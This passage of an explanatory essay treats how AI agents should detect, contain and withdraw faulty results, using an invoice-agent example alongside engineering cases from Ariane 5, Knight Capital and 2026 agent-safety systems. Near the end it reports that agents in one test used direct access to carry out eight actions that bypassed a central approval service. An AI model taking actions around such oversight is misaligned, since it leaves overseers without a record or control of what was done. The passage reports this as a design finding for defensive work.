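An agent's errors depend even more on what it is doing. It may misread an instruction or load a bad file, and then make many wrong decisions because of it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the fault typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. Checking at regular intervals therefore makes less sense for an agent than checking at particular moments, such as when it loads data that many later results will use.

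The invoice agent should have checked the exchange-rate table at 23:00, even without any sign of trouble. With a 2% chance of a bad table, 250 foreign invoices and a $40 loss on each wrong payment, the expected loss that night was $200. A $20 check that catches nine bad tables in ten would have prevented up to $180 of it.

The theory also assumes that errors happen by chance, so a job can go back, redo the work and get it right. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found came from defective GPUs and recurred on the same devices, so a restart helps only after someone removes the defective GPU. An agent that returns to its 22:55 checkpoint and loads the same table will repeat its mistake. It needs another source of rates before redoing the work.

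The same problem affects checks. Xia and colleagues can detect a fault by repeating a calculation because a passing fault is unlikely to corrupt both runs in the same way. Zheng and colleagues compare separate copies of the model because they can't assume that any one GPU is reliable. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regular comparisons of this kind that also caught software bugs, such as errors in how the copies exchanged data. But these comparisons can find only bugs that make the copies differ, so they will miss a wrong formula that every copy runs.

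When an agent asks its own model for several reviews, the reviews often miss the same errors. If each review misses 40% of errors, three independent reviews together miss only 6.4%, but three that miss the same errors still miss 40%. Adding reviews to match the √(C/V) ratio would then be a waste, because the formula assumes that each check catches every error.

Hardware teams can also compare results bit by bit, but only because they force each run to do exactly the same thing. Zheng and colleagues fix the random numbers and the order of communication, which cut debugging time by 70% with no measurable effect on training speed. Two correct runs of a language-model agent may differ in wording and order, so a difference between them is weak evidence of an error. An agent can partly avoid this problem by doing its arithmetic in code, where the same inputs should always give the same total.

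The last difference is that a supercomputer's intermediate results usually stay inside the machine, while an agent cannot undo a report by returning to a checkpoint. For an agent, the closest equivalent of checking before saving is therefore checking before reporting.

The invoice agent could hold each hour's totals until one foreign-currency total from that hour had matched the bank. Payments don't leave until 09:00, so the wait would do almost no harm. If the table was bad from 23:00, the first check would probably catch it at midnight, when the agent had converted 28 foreign invoices and reported none of them, instead of at 04:00, with 140 already in the file. Even with a good table, the nine hourly checks would raise at least one false alarm on about 37% of nights, so after a first mismatch the agent should run a second check before holding anything for longer.

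## How engineered systems are built to stop or keep running

Engineers usually decide in advance what a machine will do when it detects a fault, because it may have to respond within a fraction of a second and without human help. Some machines stop, some switch to a safe state, and some keep running with whatever still works.

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, distinguishes reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing within the time allowed. These goals conflict when an agent must choose whether to stop or continue. An invoice agent that stops at 04:00 stays reliable because it makes no further errors, but it is no longer available to pay the suppliers.

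### Stopping so that something else can take over

Gray worked at Tandem, which made computers for customers such as banks that needed uninterrupted service. Tandem built its machines from *fail-fast* modules, which either work correctly or detect a fault, signal it and stop. Each module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs for faults. When a module stops, a spare takes over. Gray contrasts this with an early theoretical design by John von Neumann, which needed 20,000 copies of each part to run for 100 years between failures. Tandem needed only two, because a fault stayed inside the module where it occurred.

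Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, defined a stricter ideal, a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, published the following year, lists three properties of such a processor:

1. It halts before other machines can see an erroneous result.
2. Other machines can detect that it has halted.
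3. Part of its storage survives the failure, and other machines can read it.

An agent that comes to doubt its results after reporting them has already missed the first of these. The invoice agent reported 140 foreign-currency totals before it saw the mismatch, so stopping now cannot make it fail-stop. It can still provide the other two by announcing that it has stopped and leaving a readable record of what it did.

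Real processors don't have these properties either, but Schneider shows how to approximate them. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of the storage. The storage processors accept a write only if both programs request the same one. If the requests differ, they signal both programs to halt. Two failures at once could still defeat the scheme, and Schneider points out that no finite amount of hardware eliminates this risk.

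It can be hard to tell that a machine has stopped. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, show that true fail-stop behaviour is impossible in a network with no limit on message delays, because a halted machine looks the same as a slow one. Staff who arrive at 10:00 to find 800 totals and no message likewise cannot tell whether the agent crashed, stopped on purpose or is waiting for a reply. One of Gray's remedies is for each module to send a regular "I am alive" message, so that its silence suggests it has stopped.

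Handing over to a spare also works only if the spare doesn't repeat the fault. Gray believed that most faults in mature software come from rare coincidences and disappear on a second attempt. To test this, he examined error logs from several dozen systems in which a second process retried whatever had stopped the first. Only one of 132 software faults recurred. Years of testing and use had already removed most of the repeatable faults from that software, so the figure does not carry over to a new agent. A bad exchange-rate table is also a repeatable fault.

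### Where stopping is safe, and where it isn't

A *fail-safe* machine goes into a harmless state when something breaks. In a lift, an electric current holds the brake open against a spring, so a power cut closes the brake. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so they come on if a pipe bursts. This design suits machines that have a harmless resting state and can reach it without the part that failed.

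The invoice run could work this way if the payment software paid only the invoices that the agent had marked as checked. If the agent crashed, any invoices it hadn't marked would go unpaid. A system that pays every invoice not marked "hold" needs a working agent to prevent a payment, so if the agent fails, invoices that should be held may be paid.

An aircraft about to land cannot safely just stop, so the systems that land airliners automatically in fog are designed to handle failures in one of two ways. When part of a *fail-passive* system breaks, the autopilot disengages without disturbing the aircraft's flight path, and the pilots take over or climb away for another attempt. A *fail-operational* system can complete the landing with its remaining parts.

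Even with a fail-operational system, the right response to a fault depends on when it appears. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defined an "alert height" in *AC 120-28D* (1999). If a redundant part fails above that height, the pilots abandon the approach. If it fails below that height, the aircraft continues and lands, because climbing away is riskier near the ground and a second part has less time to fail before landing.

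The FAA has since replaced that guidance with *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. In its sample flight manual, the cockpit displays "LAND 3" when the system is fail-operational and "LAND 2" when it is only fail-passive, so the pilots know before they descend which failures the system can tolerate. Abandoning a landing can also be dangerous. The manual warns that if the autopilot disconnects while the aircraft is climbing away on one engine, the aircraft can swing and roll sharply.

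Software also has points where it is unsafe to stop. If an agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, finishing or reversing the transfer is better than stopping. Databases handle this by grouping such steps into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. An agent without that protection should identify these pairs of steps before it starts and choose a stopping point between pairs.

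A robotaxi that pauses out of caution can obstruct traffic. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. A commentator at Stanford CIS noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which is difficult to untangle if the system treats each car as independent.

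Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when it had few cars, and the step had worked in smaller outages. Each request was probably reasonable, but a shared cause produced them all at once. An invoice agent would create the same kind of backlog if it sent the accounts staff a separate question about each of 250 foreign invoices, when one question about the table would be enough.

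Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. It is now giving them information about regional outages so that they hesitate less. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. It isn't possible to tell from the incident which remedy is better, because Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times, and dead traffic lights would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relays a local report of cars getting stuck again, this time in floodwater, that November.

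Moving out of the way can be worse than staying put. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, then dragged her while trying to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the car had not recognised that a person was underneath it.

| Design | Response to a fault | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-fast or fail-stop | Stop at once and signal the stop | Something else can take over, and it doesn't share the fault |
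| Fail-safe | Fall into a harmless state | Such a state exists, and reaching it needs nothing from the failed part |
| Fail-passive | Hand over control without making matters worse | A person is ready to take control |
| Fail-operational | Finish with the remaining parts | Stopping is dangerous, and the remaining parts are sound |

An unattended agent at 04:00 has no spare and nobody ready to take over, so two of these options are unavailable for the moment. But a harmless state is easy to provide for payments.

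### Toyota's line stop

Toyota's approach to faults goes back to a loom built by Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. The loom stopped by itself when a thread broke, because otherwise it would have woven yards of faulty cloth. This also let one worker look after many machines.

A car assembly line is much more expensive to stop, so Toyota put a delay between the alarm and the stop:

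1. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button.
2. A light and a tune call the team leader. The line keeps moving.
3. The team leader has until the car reaches a fixed point, usually the end of that workstation, to deal with the problem.
4. If the team leader clears the fault in time, a second pull cancels the alarm and the line never stops.
5. Otherwise the line stops at the fixed point, where the other workers on it have also finished their current tasks.

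A stop on a Toyota assembly line usually affects only one segment. Toyota keeps a few finished cars between segments, so the next segment can keep working for several minutes. The whole line stops only if the problem lasts.

In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord to signal a problem nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. Workers can raise small doubts because a pull causes little disruption and somebody arrives within seconds.

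If nobody decides within the time limit that a Toyota line may continue, it stops where stopping does the least damage. In the invoice run, the agent could similarly leave the pending foreign invoices until last and hold them if the table is still in doubt by then. But Toyota's rule relies on a team leader a few steps away. Overnight, the agent has to do the team leader's checking itself, and its alarm may go unanswered until morning.

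### Keeping the last good version in place

Companies run *data pipelines*, chains of programs that collect raw data every hour or every night and turn it into the tables that reports and other software use. A faulty batch can spread quickly because many readers pick it up at once. Engineers often protect the readers with a sequence known as *write-audit-publish*, a name that Netflix's data engineers popularised:

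1. The pipeline writes the new batch to a staging area that readers can't see.
2. It runs checks there. For example, it may count the rows, look for missing values and compare totals with the source.
3. If the batch passes, the pipeline switches readers to it in a single step.
4. If the batch fails, readers stay on the previous version while an engineer investigates.

When this gate rejects a batch, readers can still use the older data, so it is much less disruptive than an ordinary stop. It fits cases where slightly old data is better than wrong data or none. Engineers also choose how strict each check should be. In dbt, a widely used tool for building such tables, a failed test can produce either a warning or an error. An error makes the build command skip the tables that depend on the table that failed, while the rest of the build continues.

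Rejecting batches can leave the data out of date, which can become another silent error. If a gate rejects every batch for a week, the table is a week old but looks normal to anyone who doesn't check the date. Pipelines therefore need a second alarm for data that is too old. The gate also catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for. When a bad batch passes, engineers still have to find out who has used it, although keeping old versions makes it easy to restore the table.

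In the invoice run, falling back to the last good version works well for the exchange-rate table. If the new table had failed a comparison with a central bank's rates at 23:00, the agent could have kept using the previous day's table, and most totals would have been off by less than 1%. The same method would fail for the payment file, because sending yesterday's file again would pay yesterday's suppliers twice. The safe fallback for payments is to hold the new ones. An agent should therefore work out which of its outputs have a usable earlier version before it relies on one.

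### What a laboratory has to decide

The clause on nonconforming work in ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard that Kramer reproduces, covers results that people already have, which the line stop and the pipeline gate do not. It requires a procedure that covers six matters, each of which has an equivalent in the invoice run.

| What the laboratory must settle | In the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Who has responsibility and authority for dealing with the problem | A named person in accounts, and the steps the agent may take before that person replies |
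| What to do at each level of risk, including halting or repeating work and withholding reports | Hold an invoice if its chance of being wrong is above 12.5% |
| How serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results | The 140 foreign-currency totals reported since 23:00 |
| Whether the affected work is acceptable anyway | A total may stand if a contract fixes the dollar price |
| Whether to notify the customer and recall work | Warn the accounts staff, and block the payments at 09:00 |
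| Who may authorise work to resume | The person who can lift the hold |

The laboratory halts work only as far as the risk requires, but it must always assess the effect on earlier results. An agent designer who writes only a stop rule leaves out that assessment and the table's other rows.

The standard also requires the laboratory to record what it did. If the problem could recur, the laboratory must take corrective action, which means finding and removing the cause. For the invoice agent, that would include asking why it loaded the table without comparing it with another source.

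The clause sets no risk levels, so two accredited laboratories can respond to the same fault differently. The 12.5% in the table comes from the invoice example's prices. Accreditation bodies check that a laboratory has such a procedure and follows it. These checks are good evidence that organisations can work this way routinely, but they do not measure how much harm the procedure prevents.

### Ariane 5: a stop that followed the specification

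Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996, after its guidance units shut themselves down. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the sequence was as follows:

1. The rocket carried two identical units to measure its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software.
2. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both units tried to convert a number into a format that was too small to hold it. The number was related to horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster than on the earlier Ariane 4.
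3. The specification for such an error was to report the failure, save its details and shut the processor down. The standby unit did this first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters began to tear loose, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed.

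The number that overflowed had no use in flight. It came from a routine that aligned the units before lift-off. Engineers had kept the routine running for about 40 seconds into the flight because that had once helped Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown quickly.

According to the board, the shutdown "finally proved fatal". The programme's engineers had planned for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to switch off the faulty unit and use the spare. A design error affects both units at once, like the one fault among Gray's 132 that recurred on the second attempt. The engineers had considered this kind of overflow. They found seven variables at risk and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They had reasoned that those three could never grow large enough to matter.

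The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimates, and that an error be confined to the task in which it occurs wherever possible. The second recommendation is more useful to an agent. The attitude measurements were sound, so stopping only the alignment routine would very probably have saved the flight. If the fault had been in the attitude calculation itself, sending best estimates might also have steered the rocket off course. Ariane 5 is therefore strong evidence against a full stop over a fault in work that nobody needs, but it is weak evidence about what to do when the needed result is in doubt.

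The accident also depended on features that most office work lacks. A guidance unit can't restart in flight because it can't easily recover its attitude, and the rocket had only seconds. The invoice agent can pause for an hour with little harm. It could still repeat the fourth step, though, by writing an error code in the column for amounts, where the payment software might read it as a sum of money.

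### Knight Capital: warnings that nobody acted on

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its systems kept trading for about 45 minutes after it should have stopped, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

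Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. The eighth server still had that function, which no longer tracked how much of an order had been filled. When 212 small customer orders reached that server, it kept buying and selling without limit. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and another $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning.

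Between about 08:01 and the market opening at 09:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

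Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run the old function too, which made the problem worse.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. When harm grows that fast, it makes sense to stop first and diagnose afterwards, even if that halts good orders. Under the cost-loss model, even a tiny probability of a fault would have justified stopping. The failed repair supports Vanlightly's doubt about letting a confused system fix itself, although here it was people who were confused. Removing the latest change is normally a good first response, but it failed here because the staff had misjudged which servers had the fault.

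The emails are weaker evidence than they first appear. They concerned a different set of orders, placed before the market opened, and the SEC did not report how many similar but harmless messages the staff received in a normal week. If there were thousands, reading every one might not have been realistic. The SEC criticized Knight for not building these messages into its monitoring, which is a fault in the system as well as in the people who received them. Knight had also missed an earlier chance to learn. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the changes it made in response dealt narrowly with that fault.

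### What false stops cost

A stop can last longer than the fault that causes it. In Gray's timeline of a typical failure of a large computer system, the operator decides to restart after three minutes, and the database is running again after 17. But the terminals are not reconnected until minute 70, and users are not fully back at work until minute 90. If the alarm was false, the entire interruption was unnecessary.

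False alarms also wear out the people who answer them. Hospitals have the best measurements of this *alarm fatigue*. Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units for 31 days in 2013. The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false.

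Frequent alarms that require no action seem to make people respond more slowly to later ones. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that 87% of alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift could explain part of the delay. Responding more slowly was also reasonable, because when 99% of a ward's alarms require no action, the next one probably doesn't either.

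People often override computer warnings too. A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts from prescribing software. Some of those overrides were correct, since many alerts did not matter for the patient.

People tend to disable safeguards that interrupt them too often. In a 2006 survey, the German accident insurers' federation estimated that metalworkers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on their machines, permanently or temporarily. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010, the general alarm was set not to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. The rig's owner, Transocean, said the setting was deliberate and normal because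 the crew could still sound the alarm by hand.

Staff could easily learn to ignore the invoice agent's messages. If it messaged the accounts manager's phone whenever its first check found a mismatch, 73% of its messages would be false alarms. If it instead ran an independent second check and sent a message only when both found a mismatch, it would cut its messages over 1,000 nights from 67 to about 19, of which two or three would be false alarms. It would also miss about two more of the 20 bad tables.

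An agent can avoid much of this trade-off by separating the hold from the message. It can place a hold at the first mismatch without waking anyone, then message someone only if the second check leaves the table in doubt. Toyota's workers can raise a dozen alarms for each stop because a team leader needs only a short walk to respond to a pull, whereas someone woken by a message at 04:00 loses a night's sleep and becomes less willing to answer the next one.

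## Withdrawing results that others have already used

A hold helps only with results that nobody has used yet. By 04:00, other programs and people may already have read some of the 140 foreign-currency totals in the invoice run. The payment software won't read them until 09:00, but a cash forecast might read the file every hour, and the agent might have told some suppliers how much they will receive. Once the agent has worked out which totals are in doubt, it still has to reach every program and person that used them.

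### The output commit problem

A computer system can return its own programs to an earlier state, but it can't undo outputs that have already reached the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains this *output commit problem* with two examples: a printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed out. The system must therefore make sure of an output before releasing it, or have a way to correct it afterwards.

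Making sure takes time. One method saves a checkpoint of the whole system before each output, which Elnozahy and colleagues rate as very slow. *Message logging* is quicker. It relies on the fact that a program that starts from the same state and receives the same messages in the same order will behave in the same way. The system saves each message and its place in the order, and after a crash it replays them from the last checkpoint. There are three versions:

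- Pessimistic logging saves each message before the program's response can affect anything else. This slows the ordinary work, but the program can release output immediately.
- Optimistic logging saves messages in the background. The ordinary work runs faster, but before releasing output a program must wait until every program it depends on has saved its messages. If one crashes first, the others may have to go back too.
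- Causal logging attaches a record of any unsaved messages to each message that a program sends. Each program then holds everything it must save before an output, although recovery is more complicated.

Elnozahy and colleagues rate pessimistic logging as the fastest at releasing output, causal logging as fast and optimistic logging as slow.

A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, so an agent must also save the model's answers. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) describes a program that tosses a coin, prints "heads", crashes, restarts and prints "tails", although no correct run would print both. An agent that reported a total, crashed and redid the work could likewise report a different total.

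Logging enough state before each visible output lets a program recover from a crash and stay consistent with that output, but the log can also preserve data that a bug has corrupted, as can a checkpoint taken after a silent error. Lowell and colleagues found that saving this state added 0% to 12% to the running time of several real programs, using memory that survives a crash. In more than 90% of the application faults they tested, however, a program could not both save enough state to stay consistent with its earlier output and discard enough to escape the bug.

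### Cancelling messages

Some systems release results early and undo them when necessary. *Virtual Time* (Jefferson, 1985) describes the best-known design, Time Warp, which is used mainly in simulations that run on many processors at once. Each program has its own clock for the simulated time it has reached, and each message carries the simulated time at which the recipient should handle it. The programs don't wait for one another, so a message sometimes arrives after the recipient's clock has passed that time.

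In Jefferson's example, a program has reached time 162 when it receives a message for time 135. Everything it has done since 135 may be wrong, so Time Warp does the following:

1. It restores the last state the program saved before 135.
2. It sets the clock back to 135 and discards the later saved states.
3. For each message the program sent between 135 and 162, it sends an *antimessage*, an identical copy with a minus sign.
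4. It runs the program forward again, this time with the late message in its proper place.

An antimessage cancels its original when the two meet in the recipient's queue. If the recipient hasn't yet handled the original, both disappear. If the recipient has already handled it, the recipient goes back to the time of that message and sends antimessages of its own. If the antimessage arrives first, it waits for the original.

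In some systems, one program's return to an earlier state forces others further and further back, until all the work is lost. Jefferson shows that this can't happen in Time Warp, because no program has to go back further than the original one. He also argues that work that is later undone wastes no extra time, because the program would otherwise have sat idle waiting for the late message. The method is worthwhile only if most messages arrive on time, which he expected but had not yet measured.

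Even Time Warp delays output to the outside world, such as printing a result or dispensing money. It calculates the earliest time to which any program could still return, and releases the output only once that time is later than the time of the request. Its cancelling messages work only among programs that have saved their earlier states and can return to them.

Time Warp keeps a negative copy of every message that it might have to cancel. The invoice agent could borrow this part of the design with little effort by recording each total it sends, with the recipient and the time. This would give it the list it needs to cancel them.

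### Provisional totals and retractions

Companies that process continuous streams of data often publish totals before all the data has arrived. *The Dataflow Model*, a 2015 paper by Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes Google's approach. One example is a video service that bills advertisers for viewing time. People may watch offline and their viewing records may arrive days later, so the service can never be certain that a day's total is complete.

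The system estimates when it has probably received everything up to a given time, then publishes a total. In one worked example, it publishes a total of 5 for a two-minute period, then receives a late value of 9 and publishes a corrected total of 14. Waiting longer would have avoided the correction but delayed every total. A program that waits for all ten values in the example publishes a single total, 51. One that publishes every minute publishes 12, 22 and 33 before reaching 51.

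When a result is corrected, some readers replace the old figure with the new one, and others add up every figure they receive. The table uses figures from QCon's *Fundamentals of Stream Processing with Apache Beam* (2016), in which the true total grows from 3 to 9 to 11.

| What the system sends | Result for a reader that keeps the latest figure | Result for a reader that adds everything up |
|---|---|---|
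| Only the new amount each time: 3, 6, 2 | 2 | 11 |
| The full total each time: 3, 9, 11 | 11 | 23 |
| The full total, after cancelling the old one: 3, −3, 9, −9, 11 | 11 | 11 |

Only the last method, which sends a *retraction* before each new total, works for both readers. It also handles corrections that move a result from one group to another. Suppose the invoice agent assigns an invoice to one supplier and later finds that it belongs to another. Sending a new subtotal for the second supplier corrects that supplier's figure, but the first supplier's subtotal stays too high until a retraction arrives.

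To retract figures, a system must keep a copy of every figure it has published, and its readers must be able to reverse their calculations. A reader that keeps a sum can subtract the old figure, but one that keeps only the largest figure cannot recover the second largest when the largest is withdrawn. Apache Beam, open-source software built on the same model, had not yet implemented retractions in 2016.

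### Compensating actions

When an action can't be undone, the agent can only make up for it with another action, such as a refund. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a formal version of this for databases. A long transaction can make other users wait for the data it is using, so a *saga* divides it into short transactions, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. If a later one fails, the system runs a *compensating transaction* for each completed one, usually starting with the most recent.

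If the agent has recorded a payment, notified the supplier and sent the money, the compensating actions are to request a refund, send a corrected notice and add a reversing entry to the ledger. These actions do not exactly restore the earlier situation, because other people could see and use the payment record before the reversal, and the supplier may refuse the refund.

A compensating action needs its own justification. Suppose that requesting a refund costs $15 in staff time and goodwill, and avoids the $40 loss from a wrong payment. A refund is then worth requesting only if the chance of a bad table is above 37.5%, compared with 12.5% for a hold. At 27%, the agent should hold the payments before 09:00 but should not reverse them afterwards. If a second mismatch raises the chance to 87%, reversing them makes sense.

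The delay each choice causes is easiest to see for a single total that the invoice agent finishes at 23:30, half an hour after loading the table.

| Choice | Delay before others can use the total | If the table later proves bad |
|---|---|---|
| Save a log, then release | Well under a second | The wrong total is already out |
| Release after an hourly bank check | 30 minutes | The check at midnight catches it nine times in ten |
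| Release after staff approve it | At least 10.5 hours, so it misses the 09:00 payments | Nobody has used the total |
| Release as provisional, retract if necessary | None | Programs that accept retractions correct themselves |
| Release, compensate if necessary | None | Someone has to recover the money |

The hourly check suits the payments best, but a provisional total would be more useful for a forecast that people read during the night.

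### Stopping an abandoned plan from publishing

Several 2026 systems apply these ideas to AI agents, mostly by stopping bad work just before it is released. When an agent changes its plan, for example, the language model may still be generating text for the old one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (*Serving a Revisable World*, 2026) studied this at NVIDIA using vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. Cancelling a request did not remove text already waiting for delivery, and in 18 trials the application received 170 tokens from abandoned plans after the cancellation. In the invoice run, such tokens could include a total converted at a rate the agent had just rejected.

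Their modified server, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number and follows the rule "revoke first, preserve second":

1. The server makes the new version current. It then refuses any output with the old version number, including text already in the queue.
2. It stops the old version's computation at the next safe point.
3. It finds the opening stretch of text that the old and new plans share, and keeps the model's finished work on it.
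4. It starts the new version from there.
5. It frees the old version's remaining memory in the background.

With RETIRE, no obsolete output got through in the tests, and the new plan's first token arrived a median of 17.1% sooner than after an ordinary cancellation and restart. The researchers also replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded interruptions to coding agents. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered about 40,500 obsolete tokens and only three of nine final plans produced any output, whereas all nine did with RETIRE. RETIRE slowed ordinary text generation by about 1%.

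RETIRE controls only what leaves the server. The agent's software must decide which plan is obsolete and deal with any outside actions. If the old and new plans begin with the same bad exchange-rate table, RETIRE will keep the model's work on it because the text matches, so the agent's software has to remove the table from the new plan.

### Rejecting out-of-date work before it takes effect

An agent can also work for hours from information that changes before it finishes. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes that agents should never carry out actions themselves. They submit proposals to a central service, which does the following:

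1. It checks whether anything the proposal depended on has changed, including policies, facts and the model itself.
2. If a relevant item has changed, it rejects the proposal, and the agent redoes the work with current information.
3. Otherwise, it runs a separate check on the proposal's content.
4. If the proposal passes, it records the action under a unique identifier, so that a repeated request can't carry it out twice, and then sends it.

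The version check comes from databases, where Kung and Robinson described it in 1981. It would suit the invoice run well. If the payment software checked at 09:00 whether each total's exchange-rate table was still valid, the agent could block all 140 payments by marking the table as doubtful at 04:00, without having to find and flag each payment.

In a local test with recorded proposals, the service issued 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 actions. When one model was withdrawn partway through, the service rejected its work in all eight affected tasks, which then finished with a replacement, while eight unaffected tasks carried on. The test shows that the mechanism works, but it gives little evidence of how often it would help in a real company.

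Salas also gave agents direct access to the outside system, which let them bypass the service. The agents carried out eight extra actions that were missing from the service's records, though those records remained consistent. Comparing the records with the outside system's revealed all eight actions within about 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened. The version check has a similar gap because it can compare only the dependencies that a proposal declares.

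Relying on a central service also reduces availability, because no action can take effect while the service is down. Salas tested letting local gateways approve actions from saved copies of the rules. This worked under normal conditions, but a gateway whose clock was too far out of sync let an action through about 26 milliseconds before the new rules were due to take effect.

### Checking what an action changed

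An approved action can succeed and still change more than it should. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The database makes the change and reports success, but one of its automatic rules also adds a notification that nobody approved, and later steps continue as if nothing were wrong.

The EffectMatch system first records exactly what the application has approved. It then makes the change inside a transaction without committing it, lists everything that changed and compares the two. If they match, it commits the change. If they differ, or if it can't establish everything that changed, it cancels the transaction. It also saves its decision, which any new worker must read before continuing work that depends on the change.

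The main test covered 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, each run three times under each condition. In the normal runs, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results, while cancelling whenever a tool reported an error rejected 21 correct results. The researchers then made the runs skip a required change. Without any check, 354 of the 618 runs saved a wrong result. Cancelling on tool errors reduced this to 138, and EffectMatch reduced it to zero.

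EffectMatch had an advantage because the expected results came from earlier correct runs, which a working agent would not have. On twelve tasks, however, the researchers worked out the approved result in advance from the request and the starting data, and EffectMatch kept all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones.

One study tested whether a new process could safely take over a task. It made 540 runs across 18 tasks, in most cases stopping the process at a chosen point, and started two new processes after each run. None of the 1,080 new processes continued from an invalid result. But in 90 runs, the first process stopped after saving a correct result and before recording its decision. The new processes refused to continue in all 90, so the correct results went unused until someone could reconcile the records. Refusing is the right choice for payments, because a process that guessed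 wrong might pay twice.

The checks added about a millisecond to a typical local task, but they would not catch the invoice agent's error. If the application approves a total that the agent converted at a bad rate, the saved result will match the approval exactly. Some outside services also can't hold a change for inspection. In a test on GitHub, a site for sharing code, the system detected all 40 issues whose titles had changed unexpectedly and blocked the next step, but it left the changes in place. Reversing them would be a new action that needs its own approval.

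### Where withdrawal fails

These methods work best on programs that expect corrections. By 04:00, a doubtful total may also have reached places where no such program exists.

| Where the total has gone by 04:00 | What a withdrawal can do |
|---|---|
| The payment file | Replace or flag the total before 09:00 |
| A forecast that rereads the file every hour | Correct the file, and the forecast follows at 05:00 |
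| A program that has added the total to a running sum | Send a retraction with the old figure |
| A supplier that has received a payment notice | Send a second notice, although the supplier may have acted on the first |
| A spreadsheet that someone exported from the file | Nothing, unless someone knows that the copy exists |

Copied results are hard to withdraw because they usually keep no link to the original. If a night-shift manager pastes 20 totals into a spreadsheet, correcting the payment file does not change the copies. Sharing a link that fetches the current total, or labelling each total as provisional until 08:00, would avoid this. Both depend on the reader, who can still copy a figure from behind the link or remove the label.

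People who have acted on a result may be unable to reverse what they did. A supplier that expects a large payment might order materials because of it, and a correction two hours later does not cancel the order. Information is even harder to withdraw. Salas points out that sending confidential data to an outside system is itself an action, even when the tool call only reads something, and that nobody can undo the disclosure.

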